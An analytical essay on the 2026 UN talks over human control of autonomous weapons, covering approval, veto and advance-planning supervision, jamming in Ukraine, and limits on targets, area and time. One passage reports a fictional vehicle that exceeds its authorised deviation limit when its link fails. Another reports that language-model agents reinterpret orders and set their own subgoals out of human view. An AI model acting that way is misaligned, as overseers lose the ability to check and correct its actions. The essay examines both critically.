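On 1 September 2026, Belgium's delegate recalled that many governments had come to the talks wanting "meaningful human control", and said that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Campaigners held a side event the same day whose title included the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to the listing by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

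The adjectives differ in whether they imply a minimum. "Meaningful" control excludes some kinds of human involvement, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. "Appropriate" sets no minimum, so the right level could be high in a crowded shopping street and very low for a gun defending a ship on the open sea. "Context-appropriate" means the level depends on the context, but does not specify who assesses the context or how far it can lower the requirement.

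The United Arab Emirates welcomed this flexibility because it thought no single model of control would suit every circumstance. Sri Lanka feared that armed forces would cite the context whenever they wanted less control. The most convincing way to reconcile these concerns came from the ICRC's delegate, who said that the measures in the draft should apply to every autonomous weapon, while their details vary. On the road near the town, a bus timetable or a new report from a scout could justify cutting the munition's search from thirty minutes to ten, but no circumstances would justify a search without a time limit.

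By September the drafters had removed "context-appropriate" from the central sentence and put the relevant factors, such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities, in a separate paragraph. The dispute then moved to word order, and the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement".

Israel supported the change because the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. The United Kingdom argued that an armed force exercises control not only through people but also through procedures and technical limits on its equipment. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" could suggest that a machine controls itself. Its delegate also wanted judgement to come first, because a commander has to work out what the law requires before imposing limits that achieve it. Sri Lanka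 linked the word order to criminal liability, which depends on what a person knew and intended.

Norway and Belgium disliked the new word order but were willing to accept it if the rest of the text made the human role clear. That was a sensible compromise, because a commander will learn much more from a rule about what people must be able to do after the weapon is launched than from the order of two nouns.

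### Whether a judgement before launch is enough

The chair's draft of 1 September allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use of the weapon will comply with humanitarian law. Norway's delegate read this as suggesting that a judgement before activation would always be enough. He thought it would be enough only sometimes, because article 57 requires attackers to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate warned that a state could meet the condition by making its prediction in good faith, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act, which a careful commander may still lack.

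Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this implied constant control, which it said contradicts autonomy and is impossible in air defence. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which a person can no longer stop the attack, and that an autonomous weapon's own software might still abort it then. Israel objected to the chair's condition itself, arguing that humanitarian law does not require a human determination for each use.

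Few states in this debate wanted constant direct control. The ICRC told the group that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, only control of its effects in a specific attack. Norway therefore offered a narrower reading of the Irish proposal, in which people must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the time the law requires that judgement. The United States suggested measures "to the extent feasible" to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene.

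The Norwegian and American versions would often lead to the same result, but they differ when the enemy jams the captain's radio link. The American wording would let the captain argue that intervention was no longer feasible, so the munition could continue its search. Norway's would require the captain to show either that the munition stops when it loses the link, or that nothing on that stretch of road could change in a way that called for a new judgement. Norway's version is better for a road that civilians use, because a commander who expects jamming can plan for it. It would not rule out a gun like the Phalanx if the crew can make the necessary judgement before switching it on.

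### Requirements or a list of options

The delegates also disagreed about whether states should be required to take the listed measures. Israel wanted to introduce the measures with the words "where appropriate". Australia could not accept a text that required them in all circumstances, because it regards control and human judgement as a means of complying with the law, not as a separate obligation. The ICRC answered that the measures were already a minimum. They set no maximum area or flight time, and some required only that users be able to limit or deactivate a weapon, not that they do so every time. Pakistan's delegate said that if the text could not make the measures mandatory, it should not make them optional either.

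The United States took a position between these. It considers three measures always necessary under the existing rules on attack: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. Feasibility affects only how thorough they are, such as how long a commander can spend on the assessment. The American proposal was stricter than the draft on limiting a weapon's effects. The US delegate criticised the draft for providing only that people "can" limit them, when the law requires them to do so as necessary.

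The United States took a looser position on deactivation. It objected to the phrase "in a timely manner" because humanitarian law sets no general time limit on a weapon's operation. It preferred that weapons be neutralised, to the extent feasible, once they no longer served their military purpose. That would help with a munition forgotten in a field, but not with one that still serves a military purpose when a family drives into its search area.

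A smaller dispute concerned whether to limit the number of attacks. The December draft included this limit, but it was gone by 1 September. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit back, and Norway argued that requiring a new authorisation after a certain number of attacks keeps the results close to what the commander intended. China wanted to keep only the limit on types of target, because it considered limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive.

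The draft allowed a substantial change to the mission if "a human" authorised it. Belgium pointed out that this could mean an employee of the weapon's manufacturer, and proposed "a human operating the system" instead. An engineer who approves a new target profile from a factory may know exactly how the software works but not what is on the ground, such as an excavator beside the road.

### How the text changed before adoption

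The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. He had removed a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. He said some delegations would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, and he thought "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal.

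The chair also changed a provision on understanding the weapon. The December draft required states to ensure, through testing and training, that those concerned understood the weapon's capabilities and limitations. He considered understanding difficult to ensure, so the new wording required only that people "can" understand. This weakens the provision for supervisors, because the manufacturer's engineers may be able to understand how the munition confuses excavators with armoured vehicles even if nobody has told the sergeant.

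More deletions followed before the group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down" and blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States. It said the final version left out design and development, ethical considerations, and the requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

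Some of the deleted words were not in the December draft, which required users to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects but did not use the words "predictability" or "reliability". Those words were in the July draft, where the ICRC valued them as a way to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. In another United Nations transcript, Singapore noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, still questioned what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. Without a figure or a test, states could agree to the words and still disagree about which weapons met them. But deleting the words leaves militaries without a common starting point for setting such a test.

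The accounts of the final text differ on its legal scope. Human Rights Watch wrote that it covers only international humanitarian law, while earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told the conference's preparatory committee that the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". That phrase could include some human rights law, as Norway had pointed out when the United States proposed similar wording.

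The group also settled which weapons the text covers. Shortly before adoption, the chair stated for the record that the test is what a system "is capable of" doing, whatever its designers intended (United Nations transcript, 4 September). The text covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category. A particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves counts as a "specific group of targets", which the text treats differently. The captain's munition would clearly be covered if it searched the road for any armoured vehicle, but the captain might argue that it was not covered if it could attack only the column the scout had reported. That distinction makes sense only if the munition can tell that column from other vehicles, which the sergeant would need to check.

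### The case for a treaty and the case against

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that existing law is too general to give commanders consistent answers. Austria warned that without common rules each state would interpret the law in its own way, which could undermine it. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want binding limits before armed forces build their plans around these weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The ICRC wants a treaty to go beyond existing law, which contains no general ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

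Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate told the preparatory committee that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, that these weapons could reduce the harm war causes, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States also favours national guidelines over binding international rules, according to Reuters, and sought flexibility on human judgement. In Geneva its delegates concentrated on legal accuracy, saying that states are party to different treaties and that the text should not present good practice as a legal duty.

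Türkiye joined the consensus but put detailed reservations on record. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not want its agreement to count as evidence that the Protocol's rules bind it as customary law. It read "must" in the text as referring to obligations each state already had. It also rejected any requirement of constant direct control, any duty to share source code or training data, and any use of the text as a step towards a binding treaty.

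Nobody in Geneva disputed that existing law applies, but this does not settle how to supervise these weapons. Norway and Israel both start from existing law, yet they disagree about whether a person has to make a determination for each use. Russia's solution would leave that disagreement in place, so a captain from one army might have to keep watching the munition while a captain from an allied army on the same road did not. The stronger argument against a treaty is Singapore's fear that a detailed rule could forbid useful defensive weapons, but careful drafting can deal with that. A harder problem is that a treaty would not bind states that refused to join, and some of the most powerful armed forces might refuse.

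### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met from 16 to 20 November 2026 for their five-yearly review conference. The UN General Assembly, in resolution 80/57, had called on them to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, including 70 of the CCW's members, a majority. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters reporting, reports that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

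The CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal that a majority supports. Because some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate", the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, as its Swiss president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years for the work and may also recommend a legal form for the instrument, such as a binding protocol to the CCW.

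Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations the month before in a General Assembly committee. The Assembly can pass resolutions by vote, but any binding protocol from the new talks will need the consent of the governments that blocked negotiations in November.

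## Choosing when the human decides

The Geneva text leaves it to commanders to choose when a person must decide about an attack. The sergeant on the road near the town could authorise each strike (approval), call off any dive that looks wrong (veto), or fix before launch what the munition may hit, where and for how long (advance planning). These options differ most in what happens if the supervisor does nothing. The attack goes ahead under a veto or an advance plan, but not under approval.

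### Approval

Approval takes the most time per attack. For every nomination, the sergeant has to check that the vehicle is military, look for people nearby and judge whether the strike justifies the risk to them. But this lets the sergeant judge a particular vehicle using the latest information available. If the sergeant is too busy to answer, no attack goes ahead. Soldiers who needed the strike may die as a result, but the lack of an answer does not put a civilian bus in danger.

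Suppose a proper check takes 90 seconds (all the numbers in these calculations are invented). If the software produces 20 nominations an hour, checking them takes 30 minutes, or half of one supervisor's time. At 60 nominations an hour, each hour of fighting creates 90 minutes of checking, which requires two supervisors. A single supervisor who tries to keep up has at most 60 seconds for each nomination, with no pauses.

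These averages understate the problem, because targets often appear together. If 20 nominations arrive 30 seconds apart, the last waits 19 minutes before the supervisor looks at it. By then the lorry in the picture may have driven away or parked beside a clinic.

A force in this position can add supervisors, let some targets go or make the software nominate fewer. The easiest response is to shorten the check, and reports from Gaza describe target checks much shorter than 90 seconds. At 15 seconds each, one person can get through 60 nominations in 15 minutes, and the log will record a human approval for each. A force that relies on approval should run trials to find out how long a proper check takes, then limit nominations to the number its supervisors can properly check.

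Even with enough time, supervisors can slip into accepting whatever the software proposes. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest training against automation bias and two design safeguards. Operators should have access to the information behind a nomination, in a form they can understand, and the system should be able to explain why it proposes the target. They concede that such explanations are difficult with deep neural networks, whose internal workings are opaque even to specialists.

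### Veto

Under a veto, the machine decides and the supervisor watches for mistakes. This suits incoming attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each response, and one person can oversee several weapons as long as few of them need intervention. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, cite two American air-defence systems, Aegis at sea and Patriot on land, and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. In their view, such systems differ substantively from fully autonomous ones only in that a person carefully monitors them and can override them. This difference no longer exists if the person cannot act in time.

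A supervisor can stop an attack only if the abort command arrives within the veto window, the time between the machine's decision to attack and the last moment at which a person can stop it. Suppose this window is 25 seconds. The video and the abort command together take 3 seconds to travel, and the supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 15 to judge what to do. The total is 28 seconds, so the command arrives 3 seconds too late to stop the attack.

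An alarm that cut the noticing time to 5 seconds would bring the total down to 23 seconds. That leaves a margin of 2 seconds, which the supervisor could easily lose by glancing at a second screen. Making the munition circle once more before it dives would be safer, because it lengthens the window. Telling the supervisor to judge faster would be the worst solution, since the judgement is the reason for having a supervisor. The times need to come from slow responses as well as average ones, because people who have watched an uneventful screen for hours may take far longer than 10 seconds to notice anything.

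A veto also depends on the radio link. If the enemy jams the link, the munition will continue its attack as if the supervisor had agreed, unless its designers have made it abort whenever the link fails.

### Advance planning

A supervisor who plans an attack in advance can study maps, get legal advice and think for several hours, and the weapon needs no communications link. But the supervisor has to foresee everything that might match the target profile while the weapon is searching. If the plan goes out of date, there may be nobody able to notice.

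The Dutch government has defended a version of this, known as the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that it can work for deliberate targeting, where planners know that a military objective, such as an ammunition depot, exists and can map it with reasonable certainty. They reject it for targets of opportunity, which turn up during the operation. The conditions that justified launching a loitering weapon may change while it circles. The state would still owe civilians a duty of care, but its personnel could no longer influence what happened to those civilians.

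### Amoroso and Tamburrini's model

Amoroso and Tamburrini think the search for a single formula has produced rules that are either too permissive, like the Dutch one, or too restrictive. A rule is too restrictive, for example, if it requires the same close control over a system that shoots down rockets as over a weapon that searches for targets in a populated area. Their own model varies the amount of human control but keeps its purpose the same.

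They give the human three roles. As a fail-safe, the human prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on protected people or excessive harm to civilians. The human also secures accountability, by ensuring that somebody meets the legal conditions for responsibility if an attack by the weapon breaks the law. Finally, the human is the moral agent who makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy combatants. Token supervision can fail in each of these roles. A supervisor whose abort command arrives too late cannot prevent the harm, one whom nobody told about the weapon's faults is hard to hold responsible, and one who approves whatever appears on the screen has not really made a decision about anyone's life.

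The model then distinguishes five levels of control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The fourth column of the table matches them to approval, veto and advance planning.

| Level | What the machine does | What the human does | Form of supervision | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack | Approval | Everywhere |
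| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | Approval | Everywhere |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves it before the attack | Approval | Planned targets; people or occupied objects in places without civilians |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Watches, and can override or abort | Veto | Purely defensive systems |
| 5 | Selects and attacks within the mission set at activation | Nothing further | Advance planning | No exception proposed |

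The step from level 2 to level 3 changes the supervisor's task. At level 2, the supervisor might have to choose among four vehicles, which requires comparing them. At level 3, the supervisor sees one vehicle and a request for approval, and can simply agree.

"Bridge rules" are if-then statements that state which level of control a situation requires. The "if" part covers what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. "What" includes whether the weapon attacks or defends, whether planners chose the target beforehand and whether there are people in it. "Where" includes the presence of civilians, friendly forces and the enemy's own autonomous systems. "How" covers features that make the weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learned decision-making and operating in a swarm.

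Where no rule applies, a human must select the target, at level 1 or 2. States could allow less control only by agreeing internationally on a specific exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest level 3 for planned targets, because people have already made the targeting decision and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They also treat level 3 as the minimum for a weapon that targets people in a place without civilians, such as a South Korean sentry robot on the edge of the demilitarised zone, because somebody still has to check whether the person in front of it is hors de combat. Level 4 may be enough for purely defensive systems. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm always counts in favour of more human control.

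The default requires anyone who wants less human control to justify it, which is sensible when nobody can fully predict a weapon's behaviour. Its weakness is that exceptions need international agreement. States have agreed on none, so a strict reading would put even long-established missile defences outside the rules. If states had to agree by consensus, as they do in Geneva, a single government could block an exception for these defences. An armed force could instead write and publish its own bridge rules. It would lose the check that other states provide, but its supervisors would at least know before an attack which level of control applied.

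### A missile defence and an attack near civilians

Iron Dome is an easy case under the model because it only defends and its targets are rockets with nobody inside. Amoroso and Tamburrini name it as a system for which level 4 may be acceptable. But level 4 assumes that a supervisor can override the machine. If an incoming rocket leaves the crew 15 seconds to veto a launch and the supervisor needs 28, the supervisor cannot stop a mistaken launch, and the system meets the rule only formally. The decision that matters is the earlier one to switch the system on in that airspace with those settings.

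That is usually acceptable for rockets but less safe near aircraft, as the Patriot's downing of two friendly planes showed. A bridge rule for missile defence should therefore depend on the airspace as well as on the system's defensive purpose. If no crewed aircraft can be present, a nominal veto does little harm. Otherwise, the crew should have enough time to use the veto, or the system should have to wait for their approval.

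The munition on the road near the town is harder to justify. The company is defending its position, but the munition searches for vehicles with people inside, so it is not purely defensive, as Iron Dome is. Its targets are moving, nobody has chosen them in advance, buses use the same road, and the munition loiters. These properties all favor level 1 or 2, with the sergeant selecting each vehicle by video. If the scout had found a fuel store in a disused quarry, the captain and the legal adviser could have approved the strike the day before. The sergeant would then only need to confirm that no civilians had since arrived.

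The model's first three levels describe who chooses the target and who starts the attack, but not whether anyone can still stop it. If the sergeant picks a troop carrier by video, the strike counts as level 1 even if the link fails a second later and the crew climbs out with raised hands.

### How jamming moves the decision earlier

In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher predicted that practical pressures would lead the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop. A single remotely operated aircraft can need scores of people to run it, an enemy can jam its link, and future combat may be too fast for its operators. In Ukraine, the last human decision already comes earlier in many attacks because of jamming, although people still choose most of the targets.

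The usual method is a function called target lock. *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN on a Business Insider interview, describes how it works. The operator finds and marks a target on the video feed. The drone's guidance software then follows the target through the camera and corrects the drone's course. If jamming cuts the video or the command link, the drone continues to the marked target by itself. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that operators often lose the signal just before impact. The Hornet, a mid-range strike drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose the signal even without enemy interference, because a steep dive can break the antenna's contact with the satellite.

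Manufacturers also sell the function separately. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that one Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, fits several types of drone. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, also reports that operators still fly the drones by hand until the last part of the attack, and that full autonomy may be technically possible but hardly desirable militarily. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the use of drones with AI is growing and that jamming may be losing its effect on them.

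With target lock, the operator still chooses the target but can no longer veto the strike. How much this matters depends on how far the drone is from the target when the link fails. A drone that flies at 30 metres a second and loses its link 600 metres from the target will fly for 20 seconds with nobody able to stop it. In that time, a bus at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly 300 metres. Before marking a vehicle, the sergeant therefore needs to look at both the vehicle and the road around it, and consider what could reach the vehicle within 20 seconds.

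With some drones, the human decides even earlier. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* explains that an operator can guide a drone to the target's area, where the drone finds and identifies the target by itself. He warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres alone could make an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. UNIAN reports that, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry, another drone, the LITAVR, "identifies" its target and steers itself until impact. El HuffPost describes the same drone as identifying the target that the operator selected. If so, the drone only has to relocate something a person has already seen. A drone that picks any object resembling a tank needs much stricter limits, even if it uses the same camera and software.

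Ukraine's Spider's Web operation of June 2025 relied more on planning. Lorries secretly carried drones close to Russian air bases, and Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. It also said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting a target. Military aircraft parked on an airfield suit advance planning about as well as any target in war. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still require a person to confirm shortly before the attack that nothing had changed. That seems too strict if the planners know the airfield well and the drones cannot attack anything outside it.

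These accounts establish that Ukraine uses such drones, but they include no independent test results and don't show how often a drone loses the marked target and hits something else.

### Command exercised in advance

If links will fail anyway, militaries could stop treating constant control as the ideal. Commanders have never had it over soldiers. Under "mission command", a philosophy from the Prussian army that NATO has adopted, a commander states an operation's purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending this approach to machines. They argue that constant control makes a force easier to disrupt by jamming and slows it to the speed of its operators, and that "meaningful human command" would avoid both problems.

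The term comes from Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), which makes a more cautious proposal. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would similarly sign an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system. The directive would describe the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, and the missions it may carry out. It would also state the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function.

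Most of the work would go into preparing the directive. The commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. In the simulation, they would slow down systems that act faster than people can think, such as defences against cyberattack, and speed up systems that do very little for weeks, such as an underwater vehicle on patrol, so the commander could consider each decision at a human pace. Rehearsal could also help with a swarm, whose members make too many decisions at once for anyone to follow live. The commander would also do the hardest thinking when not exhausted or under fire.

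Devitt acknowledges a serious problem with her analogy, since medical directives often fail. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with a patient's condition, and extensive evidence shows that the documents have little connection with the outcomes that matter. War is at least as unpredictable. She answers that autonomous systems, unlike people, can be limited to functions for which planning works, and cannot change their minds about the agreement. She also holds that a directive is only as good as the information behind it. A commander who signs based on partial information, supplied to suit somebody's agenda, cannot properly take responsibility for what follows. On the road near the town, this would apply to a captain whom nobody had told about the excavator.

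Hepworth and colleagues would give the machine more freedom. Their example is a fictional mission in which an uncrewed ground vehicle takes a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. Its request for permission does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the decision when the link returns.

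Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, like the initiative of a good subordinate. It probably is when a casualty needs surgery, but the same design would be dangerous in a weapon, because the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could check its reasoning. If the captain allows the munition to search only the open stretch of road, and it follows a troop carrier in among the houses because the link is down and the captain wanted the column stopped, then the captain could never have relied on that limit. Command in advance can work for weapons, but only if the munition is allowed to do less when it loses the link.

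Their account of responsibility is also weaker than Devitt's. They accept that mutual trust, a foundation of mission command, does not apply to machines, and rely instead on controls shared across the unit. But criminal courts try individuals, so someone still has to sign the order and answer for it.

### Software agents that interpret orders

Mission command depends on subordinates who understand what the commander means. Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle receives its orders in ordinary speech and works out whatever they leave unspecified. This would probably require an agent built on a large language model, an AI that interprets and produces text. Such an agent plans its own steps, uses other software and sensors, checks the results and tries again until it reaches its goal.

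Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that these abilities displace the human judgement that the supervision of weapons relies on. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. She focuses on agents that combine information from many sources or manage a battle, and identifies four features that make them useful and risky. The agents take the initiative, for example by sending another drone to look at a vehicle without asking anyone. They interpret instructions, including those about when to consult a person. They break a commander's goal into smaller goals of their own and reorder them as circumstances change. They also remember earlier events, so they may respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer.

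If the captain tells such an agent to keep the enemy off the road tonight, it might infer that it should also stop the enemy from clearing wreckage, and nominate the tracked excavator for attack as a military engineering vehicle. The captain would see a plausible explanation and might approve the nomination without having decided that digging equipment was a target.

It is unclear how far armed forces already use such agents. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the American company Anduril, has a language-model agent at its centre. But she cites the US military's AI strategy of January 2026, which includes plans to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to the strike itself. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for technology that would let commanders direct uncrewed vehicles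 in plain language.

She requires only that human judgement be part of the explanation of why an attack happened. She argues that the judgement people exercised when they designed and tested the agent does not meet this test, because their intentions are too remote to explain a particular strike once the agent has changed the plan several times. She also doubts that people monitoring the agent as it works could follow so many decisions without a second AI system to interpret the first. With such a system, they would be judging how well the agents were performing, not whether a target was lawful.

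The most important reply is that a person still approves the final strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out the video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. Similarly, a supervisor who sees only what an agent has selected may add little to the decision.

The comparison is persuasive for a supervisor in a distant headquarters whose only source is the agent's summary. It is less persuasive for the sergeant, who can see on live video that the vehicle is an excavator. Human staff also filter what commanders see, but a commander can ask an intelligence officer what they left out, and the officer can be punished for concealing it. A supervisor who works with an agent needs some equivalent, such as direct access to the original images and reports. The 90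 seconds for a check would have to include the time to open them.

Davidovic's objection is a bigger problem for Hepworth and colleagues' proposal than for Devitt's, because their machine has to interpret what the commander wants, while Devitt's has to stay within a set of authorised actions. But even a detailed directive would fail if a language model decided what its limits meant. Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and recommends, among other things, that some parts of the controlling software not be left to a language model to interpret. Those parts should include the captain's limits on time, area and number of strikes, and the rule that the munition abandons its search when the link fails. The agent could still suggest where to search first, but it could not extend the time or the area.

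## Setting limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks

Once jamming cuts the link to the munition, the captain can influence the attack only through the operating limits set before launch, which define what the munition may hit, where, for how long and how many times. In 2019 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC held a workshop on how to set such limits. Participants worked through fictional scenarios for using autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, varying details such as the target profile, the sensors and the presence of civilians.

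Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that no single combination of controls suits every situation. However, any combination must give the user "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place of use and ensure that the attack still reflects a person's judgement and intent.

### Three groups of measures

The measures that Boulanin and colleagues describe act on the weapon, on its surroundings, or on the way people and the weapon work together.

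Limits on the weapon's use cover the type of target, the target profile, the area and duration of the search, and the weapon's effects, including how many munitions it can release. They also include fail-safe mechanisms, which make the weapon return, switch off or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area. Designers build in some of these limits and commanders set others before launch.

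Controlling the environment means operating where there are no civilians or keeping civilians out of the area. Armed forces declare exclusion zones for ships and aircraft, and on land they put up barriers and warning signs. The measures on land have a poor record. Marking and fencing minefields did not protect civilians well enough, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. The captain could put a checkpoint at the town end of the road but does not control the other end, where the enemy is.

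Closing a road does not turn the people on it into targets. A family that drives around a checkpoint to flee the town is still civilian. Article 36, a London campaign group, warned in a 2019 policy note by Maya Brehm that danger zones can reverse the burden of proof, so that people inside have to show that they are not targets, when the attacker should have to show that they are.

An operator's ability to watch the weapon, intervene and switch it off depends on the radio link, the display, their training and how long they have been looking at a screen.

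Stronger measures of one kind can make up for weaker measures of another. A warship's crew cannot judge each incoming missile in time, so they rely on a narrow target profile and on keeping civilian aircraft away. But Boulanin and colleagues expect most situations to require all three kinds of measure. The captain cannot close the road and expects to lose the link, so he or she can rely only on the limits on the munition itself.

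The experts at the workshop disagreed, as governments do, about whether the law requires human judgement no matter how good the weapon becomes. Those who thought the law doesn't require it expected that more sophisticated weapons would need less control. But both groups accepted the three kinds of measure as a minimum, so a commander can apply them without settling that dispute.

### How each limit helps the supervisor foresee the effects

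The ICRC's 2025 position paper treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. On this view, before launch, the captain has to judge every strike the munition might make, anywhere in its area and at any time during its search. The captain can do this only if the possible strikes are few, and operating limits reduce their number in different ways.

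The captain has the least to foresee when the munition is limited to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because their status rarely changes. The ICRC contrasts these with utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, because fleeing civilians drive trucks of the same shape. Suppose the captain added such trucks to the munition's target profile, and ten of the civilian vehicles on the road that evening were of the same model. Even software that recognised the model perfectly would nominate all ten as targets, because whether a truck is a lawful target depends on who is using it rather than on its model.

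Limits on area and time depend on each other. A small area is easier to check, but the check soon goes out of date. A bus at 50 kilometres an hour covers 25 kilometres in half an hour, so a scout who has just found the open stretch empty cannot tell the captain who will be on it at the end of a half-hour search. For a five-minute search, the scout would need to know only about traffic within about four kilometres. The captain can therefore gain more by launching later and shortening the search than by reducing the search area.

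The number of attacks should be limited because each strike changes the scene. For example, after a strike on a troop carrier, the burning wreck may block the road and stop a bus behind it, while survivors climb out and people from the nearest house come to help. A second strike may also have less military value, since the wreck may already have stopped the column. If the munition is allowed only one strike, a person has to look at the new situation before anyone launches another.

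Limits on the weapon's effects help the captain foresee who else a strike could hurt. With a small warhead, the captain need only consider people close to the vehicle, but a larger one might also reach the houses, so the captain would need to know who was in them.

### Counting wrong nominations on the road

The captain can estimate how much these limits help. Suppose the excavator has gone and the munition will search the road for two hours, during which 80 civilian vehicles pass (all numbers here are invented). The software wrongly nominates 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles and correctly nominates 90 per cent of armoured vehicles. The expected number of wrong nominations is 80 × 0.005 = 0.4.

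If 8 armoured vehicles come down the road, the software should correctly nominate 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 of them on average. Another 0.4 nominations are wrong, or about 5 per cent of the total of 7.6. On a quiet night, with the same software and the same civilian traffic, the captain might expect only 0.2 armoured vehicles, or one every five such nights. The expected number of correct nominations is then 0.18, so 0.4 out of 0.58 nominations, or about 69 per cent, are wrong.

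| Search | Civilian vehicles | Armoured vehicles | Wrong nominations | Correct nominations | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours, column expected | 80 | 8 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 5% |
| Two hours, quiet night | 80 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 69% |
| Half an hour, timed for the column | 20 | 8 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 1% |
| Two hours, quiet night, stricter target profile | 80 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 40% |

The third row assumes that a scout can say when the column will arrive. A half-hour search at a random time would also produce fewer wrong nominations, but it would miss most of the column, so the share of wrong ones would stay the same. In the last row, a stricter target profile wrongly nominates only 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles but finds only 60 per cent of armoured ones. It makes a fifth as many wrong nominations, but two nominations in five are still wrong because almost none of the vehicles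 on the road are armoured.

A limit of one strike also helps less on the quiet night. If the vehicles arrive in random order and the munition attacks the first one it nominates, the limit cuts the expected number of strikes on civilian vehicles from 0.4 to about 0.05 when the column is coming, but only to about 0.3 on the quiet night, because the first vehicle nominated is probably civilian. The captain gains most by waiting to launch until there is good evidence that the enemy is coming.

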